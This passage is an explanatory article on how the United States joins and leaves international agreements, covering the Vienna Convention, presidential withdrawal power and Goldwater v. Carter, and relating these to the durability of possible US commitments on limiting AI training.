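# Presidential withdrawal power and the durability of US international commitments on AI

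## How does the United States join an international agreement, and how does it leave one?

Presidential withdrawal power is a US president's authority to withdraw the country from an international agreement. Article II of the Constitution sets out how the president and the Senate make a treaty, but no part of the Constitution covers how to end one. During the twentieth century, presidents came to withdraw from treaties on their own authority, usually without opposition from Congress. This practice now matters for artificial intelligence because governments have begun to make each other promises about AI, and some researchers propose a binding treaty to limit the training of the most powerful systems. Whether an American commitment on AI outlasts the administration that made it depends on how willing the next president is to keep it and how hard it is to withdraw from.

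Whenever the United States leaves an international agreement, international law determines whether it still owes anything to the other countries, and American constitutional law determines who in Washington had the right to make the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) treats these as separate legal frameworks. So does law professor Jean Galbraith's *The President's Power to Withdraw the United States from International Agreements* (2018), which finds the international rules fairly clear and the domestic ones "messy, convoluted, and pocketed with uncertainty".

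### Four forms of commitment

In international law, a "treaty" is any binding agreement between states, but in American usage, as Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements*, the word generally means only an agreement that has received the Senate's consent. Amnesty International's *US withdrawal from landmark Paris Climate Agreement* (2026) calls the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change a "legally binding international treaty", which is correct only in the international sense, because no president ever asked the Senate to approve the agreement.

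The Constitution sets out one way to join an international agreement, the Article II treaty. The executive branch negotiates and signs a text, the president sends it to the Senate, and two-thirds of the senators present must consent. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. The president, not the Senate, ratifies the treaty, usually by exchanging documents with the other government or, where there are many parties, by lodging a document with a depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. Under the U.S. State Department's manual, an agreement counts as a treaty, whatever its title, if it enters into force for the United States only after the Senate consents. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which created the NATO alliance, is an Article II treaty.

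A congressional-executive agreement rests on an ordinary act of Congress. Congress may authorise agreements on some subject in advance and leave the executive to negotiate and join them, or it may vote on a finished text, normally together with the statutes needed to carry it out. Congress voted on the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) as a finished text, and Galbraith notes that it typically does so for major trade agreements. Much of the appeal is that a trade deal that could not get the 67 votes a treaty needs in a full Senate may well get 51.

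The president can make a sole executive agreement without anyone's approval, but only on a subject within the president's own constitutional powers. The American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* traces these powers to the president's roles as commander in chief and chief diplomat. An armistice is the familiar example, and agreements about the running of foreign embassies in the United States are another. The society describes the scope of the power as "somewhat vague".

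A political commitment is a promise without legal force. It requires no vote, and breaking it violates no treaty, though Mulligan points out that there can be strong moral and political incentives to comply. The Obama administration treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, and summit declarations are usually political commitments too.

Article II treaties, congressional-executive agreements and sole executive agreements bind the United States equally under international law. Within the United States, the choice among them affects who has a say in joining an agreement and who can claim a say in leaving it. Mulligan observes that the United States makes most of its international commitments without using the Article II process, which requires the Senate's consent. Some agreements are hard to classify. Galbraith places the Paris Agreement among those that rest either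 on the president's own powers or on an earlier statute, but does not say which.

A binding agreement of any form may also need implementing legislation, meaning domestic statutes that carry it out. If the United States leaves the agreement, those statutes remain in force until Congress repeals them, unless Congress has provided for them to end with the agreement. For example, the act that implements the free trade agreement with South Korea lapses on the day the agreement terminates.

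### What ends an obligation abroad

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the international rules for leaving a treaty. The United States signed it on 24 April 1970 but is not a party. President Nixon asked the Senate to approve it the following year, in a message printed as the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971). The Senate has never consented, according to the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014).

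The convention still matters to the United States because of customary international law, the rules that arise from the general and consistent practice of states acting out of a sense of legal obligation, and that apply without any signature. The State Department's position, which Open Casebook reproduces, is that "many of the provisions" of the convention have this status, and American courts have relied on the text as an authoritative guide to custom. However, Mulligan cites the American Law Institute's 1987 restatement of US foreign relations law, which found parts of the convention out of line with American practice. He also cites a witness who told a Senate committee in 2016 that the executive branch thinks the convention generally reflects custom, while the Senate thinks that in important respects it does not. Doubt about whether the convention reflects custom matters little when a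 country leaves under a treaty's own exit clause, because the clause binds it anyway, but it could matter when a country relies on one of the convention's other grounds for leaving.

Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty only under the treaty's own provisions or the convention's. Four of the convention's articles matter most in practice.

In the ordinary case, Article 54 lets a party leave as the treaty's provisions allow, or at any time if all the parties consent. Galbraith cites a study by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos in which 70% of the sampled agreements had a withdrawal clause.

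Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the presumption is that no state may withdraw from a treaty that lacks a withdrawal clause. A state can overcome this presumption by showing that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, but it must still give at least twelve months' notice. Certain human rights treaties are the main examples of agreements with no clear means of withdrawal.

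Article 60 defines a material breach as either violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose or repudiating the treaty in a way the convention does not permit. A state that leaves without following the exit clause therefore commits a material breach. In a treaty between two countries, a material breach by one entitles the other to terminate. If there are more parties, all the others must agree unanimously to end the treaty on this ground, either for everyone or just with the violator. A single injured country can only suspend the treaty. It may do so between itself and the violator if the breach specially affects it, but it may suspend its own performance altogether only if one party's breach radically changes the position of every other party. Arms limits fit that description well, since a state cannot sensibly keep disarming while a rival rearms, and a limit on AI training among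 rivals plausibly would too.

Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, gives states only a narrow way out of a treaty. It bars a state from relying on changed circumstances unless the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state cannot invoke the article if its own breach caused the change, and no state can use it to leave a treaty that fixes a boundary. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that the article might apply to an AI treaty if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That seems doubtful, because negotiators would have discussed this danger before signing, which would make it hard to call unforeseen later.

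Leaving a treaty on grounds of breach or changed circumstances is slow, and those grounds are narrow. Under Article 65, the state must notify the other parties of its claim and its reasons, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If any party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation commission, whose report is not binding. A government will nearly always prefer to use a withdrawal clause if the treaty has one.

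A state that leaves a treaty may still have legal obligations. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties frees the state from performing the treaty any further but preserves rights and obligations that the treaty had already created. Under Article 43, the state also keeps any duty it owes under international law independently of the treaty. Amnesty International makes this kind of argument about the Paris Agreement, saying that the United States still has legal obligations on climate change, which the International Court of Justice confirmed in a 2025 advisory opinion.

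### From decision to exit

The second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement shows how a withdrawal clause works. President Trump signed an executive order to leave on his inauguration day, 20 January 2025 (DW, 2026), but the order itself changed nothing internationally. Under Article 28 of the *Paris Agreement*, a party withdraws by notifying the depositary, the UN Secretary-General, in writing, and the waiting period starts when the depositary receives the notification. Trump gave that notification in his own name, in a letter printed in the Federal Register's *Notification of Withdrawal on Behalf of the United States of America* (2025). The United Nations' depositary notice (2025) dates the notification to 27 January 2025 and the withdrawal to 27 January 2026.

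During those twelve months the United States remained a full party. The UNFCCC secretariat's *On the Possibility to Withdraw from the Paris Agreement* (2017) explains that a withdrawing country takes part in everything until the effective date, can revoke its notice before then, and can rejoin afterwards.

The United States can announce that it is leaving a treaty weeks before it gives formal notice. In January 2026 it declared that it would also leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. The United Nations' depositary notice (2026) dates the formal notification to 27 February, so the exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, and the United States can reverse it until then. By contrast, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was a 1972 pact with the Soviet Union that limited defences against nuclear missiles, and President George W. Bush announced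 the US exit and sent the notice on the same day, 13 December 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*.

Withdrawal clauses differ in how long a party must wait and whether it must give a reason. The terms in the table come from *The North Atlantic Treaty* (1949), the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) and the Paris Agreement.

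| Treaty | When a party may leave | Who receives the notice | Notice period |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic Treaty, Article 13 | After the treaty's first twenty years, for any reason | The US government, which informs the other members | One year |
| ABM Treaty, Article XV | When it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests | The other party | Six months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article X | When it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests | All other parties and the UN Security Council | Three months |
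| Paris Agreement, Article 28 | After three years as a party, for any reason | The UN Secretary-General | One year |

The North Atlantic Treaty barred members from withdrawing for its first twenty years, a period that ended in August 1969. A member can now leave one year after giving notice to the US government, so a US president who wanted to withdraw would give notice to their own government.

The two nuclear treaties have an extraordinary-events clause, the standard exit in arms control. It lets a state leave if that state "decides" that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests in jeopardy. The state must describe the events in its notice, but nobody else has to agree, and neither clause provides for a judge. Other governments can still refuse to recognise the exit. North Korea gave notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and reversed course before the notice period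 ended. It gave notice again in 2003, and Finke reports that many members still do not accept that it left.

Three months' notice is short compared with other agreements. Finke, drawing on work by Koremenos and a co-author, puts a four-month period at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements, so roughly seven in ten require at least that much notice. His own survey lists the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but the treaty sets it at three. Some withdrawal clauses are much more restrictive. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, required two years' notice, and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons keeps a withdrawing state bound until any war it is fighting has ended.

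Every period in the table is much shorter than a four-year presidential term. The exception was the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. The agreement had entered into force on 4 November 2016, so when Trump announced an exit in June 2017, the three-year wait before giving notice and the one-year notice period kept the United States in until 4 November 2020. The wait did not delay the 2025 withdrawal. The United States had rejoined in early 2021, so a new three-year wait had ended in February 2024 and only the one-year notice period remained.

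### Valid abroad, disputed at home

The Constitution does not say who may decide to withdraw the United States from an international agreement, which is a separate question from what the United States owes other countries. The Congressional Research Service reports that scholars generally accept that the president communicates a withdrawal to foreign governments. Whether the president may also make the decision without Congress has long been disputed.

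Foreign governments can accept a US withdrawal without waiting for Americans to settle who has the power to make it. Under Article 67 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a notice of withdrawal signed by a head of state, head of government or foreign minister needs no further proof of authority. Article 46 lets a state escape its consent to join a treaty if its leader exceeded their powers under domestic law, but only if the violation was "manifest" and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. No matching article covers withdrawal. A lawyer could argue for a similar rule by analogy, and the argument would be stronger if a public statute plainly forbade the withdrawal. Where American lawyers disagree about who decides, it would be hard to show that the violation was obvious to outsiders.

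A president could send a notice that a US court later finds unlawful, and the other parties could still treat the United States as having withdrawn. A domestic ruling would bind American officials but would not by itself restore membership in the treaty. Once the withdrawal had taken effect, the country would probably have to rejoin on whatever terms the other parties accepted. Before then, the exit could be undone more easily, because Article 68 allows a state to revoke its notice. In practice, anyone in Congress or the courts who wants to stop an exit therefore has until the notice period ends, which is a year for NATO and three months for a treaty with the Non-Proliferation Treaty's clause.

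## May a president withdraw from a treaty without Congress?

A president can in practice withdraw from a treaty alone when Congress has passed no law about the exit. According to the Congressional Research Service, the prevailing view among scholars is that this is lawful if international law permits the exit. But the Supreme Court has never decided the question, and through most of the nineteenth century presidents acted as if they needed approval.

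### How presidents came to act alone

The argument began in 1793, when President Washington declared the United States neutral in France's war with Britain. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison disagreed in print over whether the president could suspend the country's treaty of alliance with France. Hamilton held that the president alone could continue or suspend a treaty, even though making one required the Senate's consent. Madison answered that a president had no more right to suspend a treaty than any other law.

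In 1798, with war close, Congress passed an act, which President Adams signed, declaring that four treaties with France no longer bound the United States. Congress has never again ended a treaty directly, without relying on the president to notify the other country. The law professor Curtis Bradley (2018), in *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements*, links the act to Congress's power to declare war, because ending a treaty and going to war were closely connected at the time. If he is right, the act is weak evidence about who may end treaties unrelated to war, such as tax treaties.

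For the rest of the century the two branches usually shared the decision. In 1846 President Polk asked Congress for authority to end a treaty with Britain on the Oregon Territory, and Congress let him do so "at his discretion". His secretary of state wrote to the American envoy in London that Congress had spoken and the president had a duty to conform. President Pierce ended a navigation treaty with Denmark in 1855 on the authority of a Senate resolution alone. In 1864, after Confederate raids from Canada, Lincoln gave notice to end an agreement with Britain on the Great Lakes without first getting Congress's approval. Congress endorsed the notice the following February, after a fierce Senate debate over whether he had exceeded his powers. Lincoln then withdrew the notice before it took effect.

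In *New Book on Historical Gloss and Foreign Affairs, Part III*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post about his own book, Bradley concludes that presidents generally acted as if they needed legislative approval, and that the main dispute was whether it should come from the whole Congress or only the Senate. Some members of Congress said during these episodes that the president did not need their approval.

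The McKinley administration is usually credited with the first unilateral exit, from parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland in 1899. But the treaty conflicted with a federal statute, and McKinley could be seen as following Congress's wishes. An executive branch memorandum of 1909 called joint action with Congress the more "effective and unquestionable" method, and President Taft sought the Senate's approval after giving Russia notice of withdrawal in 1911. In 1927, President Coolidge's administration left a smuggling convention with Mexico without any such approval. Unilateral withdrawal became common under Franklin Roosevelt and has been the norm since.

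Most of these exits were obscure. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority to Withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement* (2018) lists a commercial treaty with Italy (1936), a friendship treaty with Nicaragua (1985), and tax treaties with Malta (1995) and Sweden (2007). It also lists a Pacific tuna treaty that President Obama gave notice to leave in 2016 and then decided to keep, both times without asking Congress. The office, known as OLC, is part of the Justice Department, and its legal opinions bind the executive branch in practice, though not the courts or Congress. The main exception was President Carter's decision in 1978 to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, which led to a lawsuit, *Goldwater v. Carter*. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who was right.

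Treaty withdrawal changed from a shared power to a presidential one without an amendment, statute or judgment to mark the change. *Treaty Termination and Historical Gloss* (Bradley 2014) attributes the change to executive claims and actions that gradually accumulated while Congress did nothing. In a later post, Bradley adds some likely causes: the country's growing global role, the increasing number of treaties, the spread of withdrawal clauses, the work of State Department lawyers, and a Supreme Court that deferred more to the executive from the 1930s. Congress could still intervene when it cared enough. In 1986, it overrode President Reagan's veto and ordered the secretary of state to end two agreements with South Africa, which he did.

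### The case for the president

Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in the president. On one reading, that phrase confers powers over foreign affairs that the Constitution does not list, including the power to end treaties. The Senate's role in making treaties is then a limited exception to that general grant and does not extend to ending them. A 2001 Office of Legal Counsel memorandum on the ABM Treaty relied partly on this reading. The memorandum also claimed that a president could suspend a treaty whenever the national interest required, but in January 2009 the office disavowed the claim of unlimited power to suspend treaties. Bradley is sceptical of this reading of Article II.

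In its 2018 opinion, OLC made a narrower and better argument, based on the president's duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". A withdrawal clause is part of the treaty, so when the Senate consents to a treaty containing one, it consents to the president's carrying out that clause along with the rest. This argument doesn't require any theory of unlisted powers, but it applies only to treaties that have a withdrawal clause.

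The president also represents the nation abroad. In 1800 John Marshall, then a congressman, called the president the "sole organ" of the nation in its external relations, and the Supreme Court adopted the phrase in 1936. Because the president also negotiates and ratifies treaties and gives notice of withdrawal, executive branch lawyers infer that the decision to withdraw is the president's.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because an ambassador speaks for a country without choosing its policy. A president could likewise deliver a notice that Congress had approved, as Polk did. Marshall said in the same speech that Congress could prescribe how the country would carry out a treaty. The Supreme Court has also said that presidents remain subject to the ordinary controls of Congress in foreign affairs.

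Another argument compares treaties with appointments, which the Constitution covers in consecutive clauses. The president needs the Senate's consent to appoint a cabinet secretary but can dismiss the secretary alone. The Supreme Court confirmed a broad power of dismissal in *Myers v. United States* (1926). So the requirement of Senate consent to make a treaty does not by itself imply that the president needs consent to withdraw from it.

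The law professor Harold Koh (2018), in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, replies that dismissing officials is an internal matter. Presidents need that power to control their subordinates and ensure that the law is carried out, he argues, whereas a president who ends a treaty undoes the law. OLC would answer that using a treaty's own exit clause carries out the treaty. Much of the dispute is about whether ending a treaty carries out the law or undoes it. The appointments analogy can't settle that question, because it assumes that ending a treaty is an executive act.

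There are also practical arguments for letting a president withdraw alone. If another country breaches a treaty, a president may need to respond at once, and a threat to leave is less persuasive if Congress must vote first. Bradley adds that the framers made treaties hard to enter partly because they feared foreign entanglements, and that this fear is no reason to make treaties hard to leave.

### The case for Congress

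The Supremacy Clause of the Constitution lists treaties alongside federal statutes as "the supreme Law of the Land". A president cannot repeal a statute alone, because repeal takes a new act passed by both houses and signed by the president or enacted over a veto. Those who want a role for Congress argue that a treaty, as law of the same rank, should also end through a process similar to the one that made it, with at least the Senate's consent.

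The view that a president needs Congress to withdraw from a treaty has support from the founding generation. Thomas Jefferson wrote in his *Manual of Parliamentary Practice* (1801) that, since treaties are supreme law, "an act of the legislature alone can declare them infringed and rescinded". In a letter of 1791, Madison asked whether the president and Senate could annul a treaty with Britain or whether the whole legislature had to take part. He did not mention the possibility of the president acting alone. One justice wrote in *Ware v. Hylton* (1796) that only Congress could declare a treaty void on the ground that the other side had broken it.

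This evidence is suggestive but thin. The delegates who wrote the Constitution hardly discussed ending treaties, and Madison raised a question in his letter without answering it. As president, he also treated a commercial treaty with the Netherlands as finished in 1815 without going to Congress, although scholars dispute whether his administration ended the treaty or merely agreed with the Dutch that it had lapsed. The sources also conflict on whose approval is needed. Jefferson wanted an act of Congress, but if treaties had to be ended the same way they are made, two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve, but not the House.

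Defenders of the president reply that the Supremacy Clause was written to put treaties and federal statutes above state law, not to make the two alike in every respect. Congress can enact a statute over a president's veto, but it cannot put the country into a treaty against the president's will. Bradley suggests that because a treaty needs the president's approval to be made, it arguably needs that approval to stay in place. This argument seems too broad, because the Senate's consent was just as necessary. By the same logic, the Senate could end a treaty by withdrawing its consent, which the executive branch would hardly accept.

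### Koh's mirror principle

Koh, who was the State Department's legal adviser from 2009 to 2013, has made the fullest recent case against a general presidential power to withdraw from international agreements. Under his mirror principle, leaving an agreement requires the same degree of legislative approval as entering it did. That degree depends on how far Congress took part at the start and on which branch has constitutional authority over the subject. A president may therefore end a true sole executive agreement alone, but needs Congress's participation to end an Article II treaty or a congressional-executive agreement. As the one exception, Koh would let the president suspend a treaty for a limited time in a genuine emergency while making the case to Congress for leaving.

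He draws on two foreign rulings from 2017. In *Miller*, the UK Supreme Court held that the government needed Parliament's approval before giving notice to leave the European Union, because leaving would remove the effect of the 1972 act that gave EU law force in Britain and take away people's rights there. A South African High Court ruled that the government could not leave the treaty of the International Criminal Court on its own. The court reasoned that because the constitution gives parliament the power to bind the country to such a treaty, parliament must also decide when the country ceases to be bound. The government complied by revoking its notice.

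Neither ruling applies easily to the United States. The South African court relied on a power that its constitution expressly gives to parliament, but in the United States the president takes the final step in joining a treaty. The British judges were protecting an act of Parliament, and American implementing legislation usually stays in force even after the country withdraws from a treaty. The rulings do show that a democracy can require a legislative vote before leaving a treaty and still conduct foreign relations.

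Koh also applies the principle to agreements on which Congress never voted. He argues that Congress had in effect approved the Paris Agreement in advance, because the Senate had consented to the 1992 climate convention on which the agreement builds, a 1987 statute had called for international cooperation on climate change, and the Clean Air Act covered the domestic side. Since these measures supported making climate agreements but not breaking them, he thinks a president needs significant input from Congress to leave.

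The Congressional Research Service (2017), unlike Koh, read past practice as suggesting that a later president could leave the Paris Agreement without Congress, because the Obama administration had treated it as an executive agreement. Koh's position is also hard to reconcile with the idea that withdrawal should mirror entry. Obama joined without asking Congress for a vote, relying on old and general laws, but Koh would have a successor seek more specific authority from Congress. Trump has since withdrawn the United States from the agreement twice on his own authority.

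Koh stretches the principle further to cover the Iran nuclear deal, which he concedes was only a political commitment. He would give Congress a part in the exit because the deal worked by waiving sanctions, and the power to impose or waive them comes from Congress. He adds that Iran had sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, claiming that the renewed sanctions violated a 1955 treaty between the two countries, and that a president should not expose the nation to such claims without Congress. But a power to waive sanctions normally includes a power to stop waiving them. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2018) concluded that domestic law allowed the sanctions to return even if this broke international law, and that the president could bring them back alone by some routes.

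Koh calls the principle a variant of the "last-in-time" rule, an old doctrine under which a later statute or treaty overrides an earlier one. But as Bradley describes it, that rule governs only domestic law. Congress can stop a treaty from having any effect in American courts, but the United States remains bound by it under international law and is in breach. The rule therefore does little to settle who may end the country's membership.

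### Practice as a source of law

Bradley argues that presidents may withdraw from treaties alone, mainly because they have long done so. When the Constitution's text is silent or unclear, the Supreme Court gives weight to long-standing practice between the branches, which lawyers call historical gloss. Presidents have ended defence, tax and commercial treaties alone for decades, and Congress has rarely objected. Bradley points out that the Senate knows presidents claim the right to use withdrawal clauses, yet it still consents to treaties that contain them without attaching limits.

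Koh challenges the strongest part of this argument, Congress's acquiescence. In his classic 1952 account of gloss, Justice Felix Frankfurter described a practice that was "systematic, unbroken", long known to Congress and never before questioned. When Koh wrote in 2018, no general law required presidents even to tell Congress that they had ended an agreement, and he doubts that Congress can accept what it does not know about. Congress's silence over an expired tax treaty also does not show how it would respond to an exit from NATO. In the *Goldwater* litigation, the lawyers disputed whether there had been more than three contested withdrawals in American history.

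Another difficulty with relying on practice is that it can change. According to Bradley, nineteenth-century practice reflected an understanding that the Constitution required Congress or the Senate to approve withdrawal. If later practice could overturn that understanding, future practice could overturn the present one. Bradley seems to accept this, since he presents treaty exit as an example of how constitutional understandings change.

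The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted the practice-based view in section 313 of its *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law* (2018). The ALI Adviser's *Authority to Suspend, Terminate, or Withdraw from Treaties* reproduces the 2017 draft, then numbered section 113. Under the rule, "established practice" gives the president authority to suspend, terminate or withdraw from treaties on behalf of the United States when the treaty's terms allow it or international law recognises a ground for it.

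The accompanying comments limit the rule considerably. They note that the Supreme Court has not resolved the question, that the practice concerns lawful exits and does not necessarily support unlawful ones, and that nothing in the reasoning suggests Congress or the Senate cannot impose limits. *Could the President Unilaterally Terminate All International Agreements?*, a book chapter on section 313, reports that the drafters also cautioned that the section covers only Article II treaties.

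Courts often consult restatements but need not follow them, and this one does not independently support Bradley's view, because he was one of its three principal drafters. In 2018, OLC cited both the draft and Bradley's articles when it declared that there could "no longer be serious doubt" about the president's power to end a treaty in accordance with its terms. Bradley disagrees with OLC's 2020 claim that the power is exclusive and Congress may not restrict it. He regards it as a shared power that a president may use while Congress is silent. Bradley and another law professor, Kristen Eichensehr, told congressional staff in Brookings' *Congress's Control Over Treaty Exit* that such exits have usually fallen in a constitutional "zone of twilight", where courts often let the president's action stand.

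### Does an act of Congress make an agreement harder to leave?

*Unilateral Executive Withdrawal from Congressional-Executive Agreements* (Leynov) reports that only about 6% of the international agreements the United States has made since 1990 are Article II treaties. Congressional-executive agreements are far more common, so it matters whether a president can also withdraw from those without Congress. The question became pressing when Trump threatened to leave NAFTA, which allowed a party to withdraw on six months' notice. In October 2018, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) advised the White House that Trump could withdraw without Congress. The opinion became public only in December 2020, according to *OLC Releases Opinions on the President's Obligations Related to NAFTA* (Klehm 2020).

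Several scholars who accept that a president may leave a treaty think agreements that Congress approves by statute are different. John Yoo argues that a president who ended one would be repealing a statute, even though he co-wrote the 2001 memorandum claiming that presidents may suspend treaties at their discretion. Joel Trachtman makes a related argument about trade agreements, based on Congress's constitutional power to regulate foreign commerce.

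OLC replied that such an agreement consists of two separate instruments: a statute, which the president cannot repeal, and an international agreement, which Congress cannot make by itself and which the president can end under its terms. The historical record weighs against the commerce argument, because presidents have ended commercial treaties alone since at least 1936. Presidents have also left organisations that the country joined under a statute. Ford gave notice of withdrawal to the International Labour Organization in 1975, and Reagan to UNESCO, the UN's cultural body, in 1983, both without seeking congressional approval.

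Congress's own trade laws also support the president's power to withdraw alone. The Trade Act of 1974 requires trade agreements made under it to allow exit, eventually on no more than six months' notice, and does not reserve a vote for Congress on the decision. The act approving a 1988 trade agreement with Canada required the president to report if he decided *not* to use a particular right to terminate, which makes sense only if the choice was his. Bradley also finds the opposing view odd because NAFTA could have been an Article II treaty, and most of these critics would then have let the president leave it. It is hard to see why approval by simple majorities should restrict a president more than approval by two-thirds of the Senate.

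Unlike Bradley, Leynov thinks these agreements are statutes, but he reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks the president may give foreign governments notice that the United States is leaving, but generally cannot cancel the domestic law. He also thinks, as Bradley does not, that Congress may not unduly restrict the president's power to give that notice.

The agreement is harder to separate from the statute when the statute depends on the agreement. NAFTA's implementing act gave trade benefits to Canada and Mexico only while the agreement was in force and the United States applied it to them, so a president's notice of withdrawal would eventually have ended those benefits. Critics compare this with the line-item veto, the power to cancel individual spending items, which the Supreme Court struck down in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998). Bradley answers that Congress wrote the condition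 into the law, so a president who triggers it is applying the statute as written. Congress had also softened the effect on trade through the 1974 act, which keeps import duties at the agreed rates for a year after an exit unless the president proclaims otherwise.

OLC's conclusion about NAFTA depended on Congress not having limited withdrawal. During the 1993 debate, one House member said that leaving would require a vote of Congress as well as six months' notice. OLC gave the remark no weight because neither the agreement nor the act required such a vote, and it declined to say whether Congress could have imposed that requirement.

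## Will the courts stop a withdrawal?

In October 1979, a federal judge barred the US government from ending a treaty, but an appeals court overturned his order within two months. Judges have dismissed later challenges by members of Congress without deciding whether the president acted lawfully. Most of their reasons for dismissing these cases would be weaker if Congress had passed a law against the withdrawal.

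### Goldwater v. Carter

In December 1954, the United States signed a mutual defence treaty with the Republic of China, the government on Taiwan. The treaty was aimed mainly at the People's Republic on the mainland and had no end date, but either party could end it with one year's notice. By the 1970s, the United States wanted normal relations with the mainland government. According to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), that government insisted that the United States cut official ties with Taiwan, withdraw its troops and end the treaty.

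In September 1978, Congress passed a law stating its "sense", a non-binding opinion, that the president should consult it before any change affecting the US defence treaty with Taiwan. On 15 December, President Carter announced that he would recognise the People's Republic of China. Senator Barry Goldwater and 24 other current and former members of Congress sued on 22 December. The next day, the State Department notified Taiwan that the treaty would end on 1 January 1980.

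The trial judge, Oliver Gasch, dismissed the case on 6 June 1979 because the Senate was considering three resolutions that might settle the matter. Within hours the Senate voted 59 to 35 for the wording of a resolution that would require its approval to end any mutual defence treaty. Senators then disagreed over whether the resolution would apply to a notice already given, and they never took a final vote on it.

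The plaintiffs returned to court, and in October Gasch ruled for them in *Goldwater v. Carter*. He held that withdrawal needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses, and he barred the secretary of state from carrying out the notice without it. The treaty allowed either "party" to leave, and in his view the party was the United States, not the president. He also reasoned that a president who cannot amend a treaty without the Senate should not be able to end one alone. He limited the ruling to cases like this one, which involved a major defence treaty with a faithful ally that had not broken its terms.

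Seven judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided the appeal. Four upheld Carter's notice, two would have dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had no right to sue, and one sided with the plaintiffs. The four warned that if every exit needed two-thirds of the Senate, just over a third of the senators could keep the country in a dangerous alliance that everyone else wanted to leave.

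Even so, the D.C. Circuit approved the exit only "in these precise circumstances". The treaty had an exit clause, the Senate had not reserved a role in using it, and the United States no longer recognised the other party as a government. The judges declined to say whether a president could unilaterally withdraw from NATO, since doing so would not mean ending recognition of the other members. They also left open whether the Senate could reserve a vote on exit when it consents to a treaty.

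The U.S. Supreme Court disposed of the case on 13 December 1979, nineteen days before the treaty was due to end, without hearing oral argument. It voted six to three to vacate the appeals court's judgment and order Gasch's court to dismiss the complaint, but no five justices agreed on a reason.

| Justices | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rehnquist, Burger, Stewart, Stevens | Dismiss | Political question |
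| Powell | Dismiss | Not ripe, because Congress had not formally opposed the president |
| Marshall | Dismiss | None given |
| Blackmun, White | Hear the case | The issues needed full argument |
| Brennan | Uphold Carter | The exit followed from the president's power to recognise governments |

Under the political question doctrine, courts leave certain disputes to the president and Congress. In applying the test from *Baker v. Carr* (1962), judges mainly ask whether the Constitution assigns the issue to another branch and whether there are legal standards for deciding it. They also weigh practical concerns, such as the embarrassment of different branches giving foreign governments different answers.

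William Rehnquist, writing for four justices, found no such standards. The Constitution does not say how treaties end, and he thought different treaties might call for different procedures. The case also concerned foreign relations, specifically a promise to use force in another country's defence. Congress, unlike a private litigant, had its own means of resisting a president. He contrasted the case with the 1952 steel seizure case, *Youngstown*, in which private companies challenged a presidential action with large domestic effects.

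Lewis Powell thought Rehnquist's reasoning went much too far. If a president declared a defence treaty in force after the Senate had rejected it, he wrote, that too would be a political question under this reasoning, although the Constitution plainly answers it. Powell saw deciding which branch holds a power as ordinary constitutional interpretation, and William Brennan agreed with him on that point.

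### What the justices left open

A commentary in Legal Times describes a general belief that Congress "lost" *Goldwater* and that the decision rules out later challenges. Taheran (2023), in *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination*, finds that lower courts have treated the case as a rule against hearing challenges to treaty exits, and the executive branch has treated it as broad permission to act alone.

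The Supreme Court neither upheld Carter's withdrawal nor held that the issue was a political question. Only Brennan voted to uphold what Carter did, and he relied on the recognition power, which most treaty exits don't involve. Only four justices, one short of a majority, called the issue a political question. The Court also vacated the appeals court's judgment, the one appellate ruling in the president's favour. Rehnquist wrote that this was needed to keep a ruling on a political question from having legal consequences. Carter still got the result he wanted, because no court order prevented the treaty from ending on schedule.

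Powell's Supreme Court opinion is the most useful to anyone bringing a new case. He wrote that if Congress had challenged the president's authority "by appropriate formal action", "it would be the duty of this Court to resolve the issue." The 59–35 vote did not meet that condition, because it was not final and might not have covered the Taiwan treaty. A statute forbidding withdrawal surely would meet it. A final resolution by one chamber might also have been enough, since Powell noted that neither the Senate nor the House had rejected the president's claim.

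Powell wrote only for himself, but his vote could have changed the outcome. If Congress had formally objected, he and Brennan would have voted to decide the case, and Harry Blackmun and Byron White already wanted to hear it. With Rehnquist and three other justices opposed, whether the Court took it up might have depended on Thurgood Marshall, who gave no reasons for his vote.

### Kucinich v. Bush

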